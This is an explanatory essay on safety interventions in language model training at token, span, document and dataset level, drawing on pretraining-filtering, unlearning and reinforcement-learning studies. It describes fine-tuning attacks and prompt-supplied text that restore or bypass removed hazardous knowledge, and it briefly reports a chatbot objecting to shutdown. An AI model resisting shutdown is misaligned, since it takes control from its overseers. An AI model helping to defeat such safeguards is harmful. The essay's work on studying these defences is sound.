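# Choosing the unit of intervention in language model safety training: token, span, document or dataset

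## Units of intervention and how training uses text

The unit of intervention in language model training is the stretch of text that shares one training decision. Developers who want a model to know nothing about culturing a dangerous pathogen can remove every document on the subject, or only the sentences about it. Developers who want a chatbot to stop inventing facts can penalise a whole answer or only the invented claim inside it. The smallest unit is the token, a word or word piece that the model reads and predicts one at a time. The larger units are the span (a run of consecutive tokens, such as a phrase, a sentence or a claim), the document or whole response, and the dataset. The choice matters because harmful and harmless text usually appear together. Acting on a large unit removes or penalises harmless text too, while acting on a small one requires someone to locate the harmful text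 precisely.

Some developers already intervene on units of more than one size in a single model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered sexual and similar content out of the pretraining corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal identifiers from all of the pretraining data. Such scrubbing normally deletes or replaces a name or number and leaves the surrounding text in place. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing its newest model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays Reuters. Moonshot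 had removed cybersecurity material from both the text corpus and the reinforcement learning practice tasks, so the 9.5-point gap measures the combined effect of the two removals.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a sequence and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An optimiser repeatedly computes the gradient of the summed loss and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nobody labels which facts are worth learning, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models capabilities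 "essentially indiscriminately". They argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the model has it. Some developers add mid-training, or continued pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective for this stage that sums over only the response tokens, so the model reads the instruction but is not trained to predict it. Fine-tuning can also be used as an attack. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on, say, virology papers to restore what the developer removed. Researchers use this adversarial fine-tuning to test how thoroughly a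 removal worked.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text. It answers a prompt, a scorer grades the answer, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The scorer may be a program that checks the result or a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring checks wherever a task had an objective answer and using a learned reward model elsewhere. Either kind of scorer can give an outcome reward, which is one number for the finished response; a process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response a score should strengthen or weaken, and it gets harder as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang,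 2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem, about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a hard competition exam, and about 131,000 for a software agent working through some 64 turns.

### Four interventions

Filtering changes the text a model is trained on. The developer names a forget domain, the knowledge the model should lack, and a retain domain, the knowledge it should keep. The developer then uses a keyword list or a classifier (usually a small model that sorts text into categories) to find text in the corpus that belongs to the forget domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring field to retain. They filtered whole documents in some runs and single tokens in others. Token removal replaces the token with a placeholder.

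Loss masking is a milder intervention. The model still receives the token as input, but its prediction of that token does not count toward the loss. Fine-tuning on responses alone, as described above, is a familiar example in which the instruction is masked.

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Some methods lower the probability that the model outputs forget-domain text. Others, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, change its hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced one such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model further so that its representations of every token in forget-domain text move toward one fixed random vector. A second loss term keeps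 its representations of retain-domain text close to those of the original model.

In reinforcement learning, reward assignment determines which parts of a response a reward or penalty applies to. If a fact-checker finds one false sentence in a twenty-sentence answer, the developer can lower the score of the whole answer, which also penalizes the nineteen accurate sentences, or penalize only the false sentence.

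### What choosing a unit does to the formulas

Filtering, loss masking and the simplest kinds of unlearning all fit one expression:

loss = −Σ w_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and w_t is a loss weight. Ordinary pretraining sets every w_t to 1, and a loss mask sets some to 0. A negative weight trains the model to give the token a lower probability, as the crudest unlearning methods do. *DETER* (2026) studies suppression, a related method that applies an opposing gradient to forget-domain text during pretraining, while the model is still learning everything else.

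A developer with complete information could choose a separate w_t for every token in the corpus. Nobody has that information, so developers tie weights together. Choosing the document as the unit means requiring w_t to take one value at every position in the document. If u stands for a unit and w_u for its single weight, the expression becomes

loss = −Σ w_u × (sum of log p over the tokens in u)

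and a document of a thousand tokens has one setting where it could have had a thousand. Whatever the developer decides about its worst sentence then applies to its best one too. The options also nest. Any pattern of weights available at the level of documents is available at the level of tokens, by giving all the tokens of a document the same weight, while the reverse does not hold. On paper, then, the finer unit can never be worse. It can lose in practice because the developer chose the finer weights badly, or because choosing them well cost too much.

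Dataset-level interventions treat an entire source as one unit. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) writes the pretraining objective as a weighted sum over K domains, Σ w_k × (average loss on domain k), with weights that add up to 1. Sampling within a domain is uniform, so every sequence in it has the same expected weight. *DataFlex* (2026) distinguishes these mixture weights, which take effect when the training program samples its data, from weights on individual training samples, which take effect when it computes the gradient. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a domain as one cell in a partition of the corpus, and observes that no optimiser can recover a distinction that the partition has erased. For example, if a chemistry collection is a single domain and half its papers are hazardous, changing the mixture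 weight raises or lowers the weight of both halves together.

Decisions about units of different sizes interact. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), mathematics was nominally half of the data mix but only 43.58% of the tokens that counted toward the loss, because the loss masks excluded a larger share of the mathematical text. A developer who masks tokens for safety may unintentionally change the effective data mix in the same way.

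Reinforcement learning has the same structure. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the gradient that raises the expected reward splits into one term per token. In the derivation of Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, it takes this form:

policy gradient = average over responses of Σ A_t ∇ log p(y_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

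The symbol ∇ marks the direction of parameter change that makes token y_t more probable. The advantage, A_t, is how much better the outcome is, on average, after this token than it usually is from the same point in the response. A positive A_t makes the token more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, so A_t has the same role as w_t in pretraining. Here too, choosing a unit means making A_t equal across a stretch of text.

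Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models, gives every token in a response the same advantage A_t. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, even where the answer contains a mistake, and every token of the wrong answers gets about −0.58. Zhang calls this crude, though workable for shorter responses. In a long agent run, one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

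Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, lets A_t vary from token to token. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each point how well the response will end, and uses the changes in that estimate, together with the final score, to credit individual tokens. Shen and colleagues say the critic roughly doubles the memory and computation needed, since it has to be about as capable as the model. They add that its estimates become unreliable when the only reward is a right-or-wrong score at the end.

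### Targets and context

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a token's target role, in which the model learns to predict it, from its context role, in which the model uses it to predict later tokens. In the weighted loss, token x_t has its target role in its own term, log p(x_t | earlier tokens), and its context role in every later term, where it is one of the earlier tokens. The paper separates the roles by writing the loss with two streams, one for the tokens the model must predict and one for the tokens it reads. Ordinary training puts the same text in both streams.

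The weight w_t affects a token only in its role as a prediction target. Suppose a developer wants to intervene on the word "toxin" in the sentence "The technician stored the toxin at minus eighty degrees". Under a loss mask, the model is not trained to predict "toxin" after "The technician stored the". But the word remains in the context when the model is trained to predict "at minus eighty degrees", so the model may still learn how people store toxins. Token removal prevents this by replacing the word with a placeholder and masking the placeholder's loss, but it leaves the sentence incomplete. Rathi and Radford describe the same trade-off, noting that masking keeps the context coherent but might let the model build useful representations of the masked tokens.

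Dropping the whole document goes further than masking or removing part of it, because it eliminates every term of the sum. "Toxin" and all its neighbours are lost as targets and as context. Masking every token in the document has the same effect if the document does not share a context window with another, because no term remains in which its tokens could serve as context. The difference between masking and removal therefore matters only when the unit is smaller than a document.

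### Labels, units and roles are separate choices

A developer has to decide how much text receives one label, how much text shares one training decision, and which of the text's roles in training the decision acts through. Making one of these choices does not settle the others, though it is easy to talk as if it did.

The unit of labelling is the stretch of text that receives one label from a person or a classifier, and it can be coarser than the unit of intervention. In one of Rathi and Radford's experiments, a language model labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited the label of the text around it. A classifier trained on these labels then filtered individual tokens. PPO similarly turns one score per response into a different advantage for each token. The unit of labelling can also be finer than the unit of intervention, as when a developer discards a whole page because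 it contains one word on a blocklist.

After finding the right tokens, a developer must still choose whether to act on their role as input or as prediction targets. The developer can mask a token's loss but leave the token in the input, or keep its loss and add a mark to the input so that the model processes the token differently. Yuan and colleagues corrupted training text in one role at a time and conclude that choosing the tokens and choosing the role are separate decisions.

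A training run can also use different units for different purposes. *DETER* combines filtering, which removes medical text from ordinary training, with suppression, which trains against medical ability. Suppressing only the tokens that a classifier marked as medical damaged the model's biology ability less than suppressing whole medical documents at the same general loss. However, suppressing whole documents made the medical ability harder to restore by fine-tuning. *DETER* acknowledges that errors in the token labels may account for part of this second result, so it is not clear evidence against token-level suppression. It still gives developers reason to consider using different units for filtering and suppression, because the data most useful for suppression need not be the data that should be removed from pretraining.

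### An invented corpus

A filter's precision is the share of removed text that was hazardous, and its recall is the share of hazardous text that it removed. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, 50 documents are 60% hazardous, which makes 30,000 hazardous tokens. Another 200 documents are benign except for 2% of their text, perhaps a stray paragraph or a quoted recipe, which adds 4,000. The remaining 750 are clean, so the corpus holds 34,000 hazardous tokens out of a million.

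| Filter | Tokens removed | Hazardous tokens removed | Harmless tokens lost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 50 mostly hazardous documents | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 88% | 60% |
| Drop all 250 documents with any hazardous text | 250,000 | 34,000 | 216,000 | 100% | 13.6% |
| Remove single tokens, with 90% recall and 90% precision | 34,000 | 30,600 | 3,400 | 90% | 90% |

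The document filter's problem is the last 4,000 hazardous tokens, which are spread across 200 lightly contaminated documents. Each of these documents contains 20 hazardous tokens and 980 harmless ones, so the developer loses 49 harmless tokens for every hazardous token removed, and the filter removes a quarter of the corpus. The token filter removes 34,000 tokens. This equals the number of hazardous tokens because the filter's precision equals its recall, but 3,400 of the removed tokens were harmless and 3,400 hazardous ones remain.

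A developer might drop the fifty documents and leave the short passages in the training data. Whether that is safe depends on how much a model can learn from twenty tokens at a time. Rathi and Radford cite a worrying precedent in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training documents were in English with occasional short runs of French, yet researchers could still get it to produce basic French.

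The example favors the token filter because it assumes accurate token labels. The filter can lose only 3,400 of the corpus's 966,000 harmless tokens if its false-alarm rate is about 0.35%. At a rate of roughly 2%, it would delete some 20,000 harmless tokens, as many as the filter that drops fifty documents. Its precision would fall to about 60%, and its only remaining advantage would be a recall of 90%, compared with the document filter's 88%. Real classifiers make errors at this rate and higher. Rathi and Radford's best one mislabeled 11% of tokens, counting both kinds of error.

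The example also assumes that the harm comes from the labelled tokens. Rathi and Radford concede that this may not be entirely true. Their classifier identifies tokens about the forget domain as a proxy for tokens that build ability in it. But some text can build that ability without containing any knowledge from the domain. If a model can work out a hazardous procedure from passages that each appear harmless, even a filter with perfect recall won't prevent it from doing so.

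Data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to what a model can do, offers a partial check on this assumption. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, describes a test on a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had strictly filtered its pretraining data. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the forget-domain text that accompanies the WMDP test, and scored each token by its contribution to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these scores raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from random filtering. Some tokens evidently have far more influence than others, which is encouraging for interventions on small units. But the test compared this filtering only with random filtering, so it does not establish that a classifier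 looking for hazardous content would have picked the same tokens.

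## Removing whole documents to keep out biological-threat knowledge

The most direct way to test a content classifier is to delete what it flags, train a model from scratch on the rest, and see what the model fails to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this with whole documents. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose users can fine-tune away any training to refuse dangerous requests. They hypothesized that dangerous knowledge would be much harder to bring out of a model that had never learned it.

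The forget domain was the virology, genetics and laboratory technique covered by the biology questions in the WMDP test. This material is a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, so the researchers could publish most of their method.

### A word list, then a classifier

The filter's first stage is a list of terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues took 15,231 of the scientific papers that WMDP's makers had collected on the forget domain and used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract terms unlikely to appear in general text. The model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in forget-domain papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

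A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. String matching cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents this way, using almost no compute. The developer can discard the remaining 8.42% (about 34.5 million of 410 million documents) or send them to the second stage.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all of WMDP's labelled examples are scientific papers, but a web corpus may hold the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam. The team therefore had a model rewrite papers in those forms and added web pages that Llama had labelled. ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above a low threshold, a probability of 0.0105. Building and running both stages used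 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

### What the filtered models failed to learn

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, which the paper calls annealing data, were a mid-training mix with much more science. The "strong filter" used the word list alone in both phases. The "weak filter" did the same for the web text, but for the annealing data it added the classifier, which let back in nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. Models with filtered data trained on a little of it more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

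WMDP had to be corrected before it could measure the result, because some of its questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, and always picking the longest scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a "cloze" version, which never shows the model the options together and counts the option it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

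| Filter | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

The cloze scores fell to chance or close to it, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 or 10 points above chance. An attack that worked on only one of the two formats led O'Brien and colleagues to suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of that margin.

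MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the other three general tests cover common sense and reading comprehension. None of them shows a clear loss. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, on which the filtered models' scores differed by nearly seven points. Small differences in this table, including the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU, probably mean little.

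### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold and pretrained a model from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over random guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8.

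By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the margin on the full set of WMDP biology questions, including the guessable ones, and the strong filter removed 46%. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their raw scores, though the studies used different models and data. Chen and colleagues give neither their model's parameter count nor the share of documents they removed, so the remaining gap is hard to explain.

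They compared classifiers ranging from a list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a written description of the forbidden content. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. The prompted Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

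Chen and colleagues then filtered real data. The small classifier worked on its own, and adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding a prompted classifier as a second step produced a model that did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that a prompt may be too imprecise a way to define harm. A classifier's score on the test set was a poor guide to what the filtered model would know.

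Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. More aggressive filtering lowered performance most in chemistry and biology.

### Fine-tuning attacks

Chen and colleagues left it to future work to test how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore. O'Brien and colleagues had tested this by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's forget-domain papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The longest of the earlier tests they list ran for 3,000 steps, and most stopped far sooner. Their test also favoured the attacker, since WMDP's questions came from the same body of papers.

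The researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal representations of text on the topics it is meant to forget. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. A small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers returned these models' biothreat scores to the level of unfiltered models. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid the protection, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

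But the filtered models did learn from the biology papers. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, counts a model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, and the filtered models met that standard. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more. They put more hope in the scarcity of training text. WMDP and its corpora cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is a reasonable argument about a lone amateur, but it is weak when the attacker is a state laboratory.

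### Hazardous text in the prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget-domain papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question (closed-book), but close to the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract (open-book).

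The filter removed facts but left the model able to read a technical passage and use it. Removing spans or tokens instead of whole documents would presumably leave the same gap, because developers want to keep that reading ability. The gap matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model's help would be limited. That depends on whether the person struggles to find the text or to understand it, and their test did not measure how much a model helps a novice understand it.

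Models with both document filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a company that keeps its weights private, a filtered model's ability to use supplied text could be useful. EleutherAI suggests giving trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive research and withholding the database from everyone else.

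### Why developers remove whole documents

Developers filter whole documents largely because it takes less work than filtering smaller units. In O'Brien and colleagues' web corpus, one decision about a document covers about 1,200 tokens on average. Document labels are also easier to get. WMDP had already sorted 24,453 papers into the forget domain and 66,360 into general biology, which was enough to build a word list and train a classifier without anyone marking the hazardous sentences inside a paper.

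Every document that survives the filter also remains whole, without the incomplete sentences that token removal leaves behind.

Removing whole documents also fits the way developers already prepare data. They collect web text as documents, remove duplicates and discard pages of poor quality. The web corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had already been through a quality filter when the team began its work. Developers can add a hazard score as another reason to drop a page without changing the training program. They can also easily replace what the filter removes. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of text so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

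### What a whole-document decision costs

O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data. The sample includes a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. These are labelling errors, and a better classifier could correct them without changing the unit of intervention.

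Other removals in the sample illustrate a problem that better document labels would not solve. One is a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, and another explains why doctors combine antibiotics against resistant bacteria. If such a document also contains a passage from the forget domain, the developer must either lose useful medical information or keep the passage.

The reverse case is a mostly benign document with a short hazardous passage. Whether a filter removes it depends largely on how the filter combines the document's parts into one score. The ModernBERT filter scores a document by its worst chunk, so it removes a whole textbook because of one chapter on viral genetics. O'Brien and colleagues' word list counts terms without regard to document length, so it also flags long documents more easily, but it can miss a very short passage that contains only one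 listed term. Chen and colleagues' list of names measured density instead, so a dangerous paragraph in a long report counts for little and may stay in. A developer can choose between these errors, but any rule that scores whole documents must either keep the hazardous passage or remove the benign text around it.

The filters removed an uncertain amount of harmless text. On labelled test documents that included web pages, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. That test set was unusually rich in biology, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the corpus. The annealing data give a rough indication, since the classifier cleared about 3.9 million documents there that the word list alone would have removed.

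EleutherAI concludes from the steady benchmark scores that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The evidence supports this for the abilities these benchmarks cover. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested the biology a model should keep, they used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. A doctor or public-health official would notice gaps in those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much data may affect a model in ways standard benchmarks miss. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering directly with token filtering, which is necessary to measure how much removing whole documents adds to these side effects.

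Some researchers have rewritten documents instead of removing them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned unsafe web text into safer narratives. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the forget-domain papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it raised biothreat scores on several tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

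### What developers disclose

In 2025 EleutherAI complained that developers who reported safety filtering did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or the measured effect. Disclosures are still thin in late 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact content". Reflection presumably scrubbed personal identifiers span by span, but the report does not state whether it filtered sexual content by passage, page or whole site. The report does not name biological or cyberattack material among its categories, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future training. It gives no results for an unfiltered Beam, so readers cannot tell from the model's safety scores what the filtering achieved.

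Moonshot disclosed more about the effect of its removals. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to the security material in its mid-training data and reinforcement learning tasks, then removed that material while keeping the general coding tasks. The drop from 90.5% to 81% was on a test that gives the model the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint, the compiled program and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

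Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the removals prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Timing may be part of the reason. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its product site, Kimi, as a post-trained version of K3, which means it started with whatever security knowledge was already in K3, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the start of training. The kind of ability probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work on precise facts found in a small share of documents, and doubt that it works on tendencies such as toxicity. Writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep.

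Neither Constantin nor Maier says whether Moonshot removed text by dropping whole documents, cutting passages out of them or excluding entire sources. In reinforcement learning, Moonshot apparently removed whole practice tasks.

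## Removing single tokens to keep out medical knowledge

A filter that drops every page about a hazardous subject still lets through pages that mention it in passing. GPT-2 shows how much a model can learn from such mentions, because it picked up some French from an English corpus. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the model on 40 gigabytes of web text after removing non-English pages, which amounts to a document filter against other languages. A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of remaining French, or one part in 4,000. The French appeared inside English pages, for example where a writer quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds a translation. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 when translating French into English, as measured by BLEU, which rates overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. The best system of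 the time that learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

In the other direction, from English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than swapping the words one by one. Radford and colleagues attributed the difference between the two directions to the model's very strong English. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, stray passages will help most where the model is already good at the neighbouring subject, which is the subject the developer wants to keep.

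Estimates of influence support the same conclusion. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters would change if the models had also trained on a given piece of text. They could divide the estimate among the text's tokens, and sometimes a single phrase or sentence accounted for most of it. The method approximates small changes around an already trained model, and they expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training.

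Another of their findings suggests that a filter that works by subject could miss influential texts. They traced a chatbot's objection to being shut down to the training texts that most influenced it. For an 810-million-parameter model, these texts merely shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene with the computer Hal from a science fiction novel and a story about a man close to death in a desert. This example concerns an attitude, and medical facts may behave differently, but it lends some support to Rathi and Radford's concession that text can build an ability without containing knowledge from the domain.

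Rathi and Radford also measured how medical content is distributed in their corpus. Their token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents and more than 10% medical tokens in another 37%. The remaining 40% or so contained up to 10% medical tokens, though some of these must be false positives. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter on this corpus therefore removes about one harmless token for every medical one, and still misses medical tokens scattered through the other documents.

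### The experiment

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the forget domain. They based its boundary mostly on what medical exams cover. The domain includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology. It excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, as well as biochemistry and genetics without a medical purpose.

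The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even the largest model did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary web text, which would have left nothing to remove. At each size they trained one model on all the data, one with medical documents filtered out, one with the loss on medical tokens masked, and one with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder. The document and token classifiers used the same pair of small language models. Each classifier ran at the threshold that maximized its F1 score, except in experiments that varied the threshold.

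Rathi and Radford's basic measurement was loss on held-out text. They used PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv papers for biology, and physics, mathematics and philosophy papers for everything else. They cleaned these test sets in two steps, removing first documents and then individual tokens from the wrong domain. Without the second step, a model that had learned no medicine would have looked worse at biology whenever a biology paper mentioned a disease.

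### Less damage to biology at the same medical loss

Any filter can remove more medical content at a lower threshold, so comparing filters at one threshold shows little about the effect of the unit. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a series of 521-million-parameter models with each kind of filter, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They plotted each model's medical loss against its biology loss, giving one curve for each kind of filter.

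Across the whole curve, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss. This is the study's best evidence for filtering tokens rather than documents, because it doesn't depend on choosing a fair threshold. However, it comes from a single model size and a single pair of domains.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's main result compares the compute used to train each filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model had used more than 7,000 times as much compute with token removal, and about 30 times as much with document filtering.

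These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. When developers scale the amount of training text with the size of the model, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A factor of 30 then means that the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a factor of 7,000 means that the token-filtered model does about as well as one with 22 million. Every model in the series is larger than that, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the trend line past the data.

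The gap between 30 and 7,000 also looks larger than the difference in loss behind it, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a medical loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one 56% higher. Token removal still clearly works better, but the roughly 230-fold ratio between the slowdowns doesn't mean that the model learned 230 times less medicine.

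Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but it is uncertain whether this will continue. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few samples that slip through. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from the small amount left in its training data after filtering.

### Exams and open questions

Loss masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens, so loss is a slightly unfair test of the method. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions.

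On two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American, all the filtered models scored near chance. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical parts of MMLU. Filtering did not lower scores outside biology and medicine, but token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. The difference between token and document filtering was enormous in compute but modest in exam scores, partly because a multiple-choice score can't fall much further once it is near chance.

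Open questions showed the differences between the models more clearly. The researchers used health questions that people commonly type into search engines and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the paper's main text, the token-filtered models gave coherent and relevant answers a quarter as often as the unfiltered model, and correct answers a tenth as often. In the chart's caption, the drop is threefold for coherence and relevance and up to twentyfold for correctness. The tenfold figure for correctness is safer to use. Document filtering had a milder effect, and no filter did much harm to answers on everyday instructions.

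In the sample answers to a question about how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also suggested food poisoning, but named Salmonella and E. coli. The model with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one with removed tokens described a kind of cell division. The document-filtered model had evidently learned that botulism is connected to food, which a page about canning vegetables might mention.

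Filtering is also more effective when it starts early in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens only partway through training. Waiting until 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective. They suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by training a filtered model for the public, then adding the missing text to make a full version for trusted users.

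### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

A model without medical knowledge may still produce confident medical nonsense, so a developer would want it to decline medical questions. There was reason to expect that removing medical tokens would make this harder to teach, because earlier research had found that models which saw less toxic language in pretraining were harder to train to respond to it properly.

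Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with tokens masked refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

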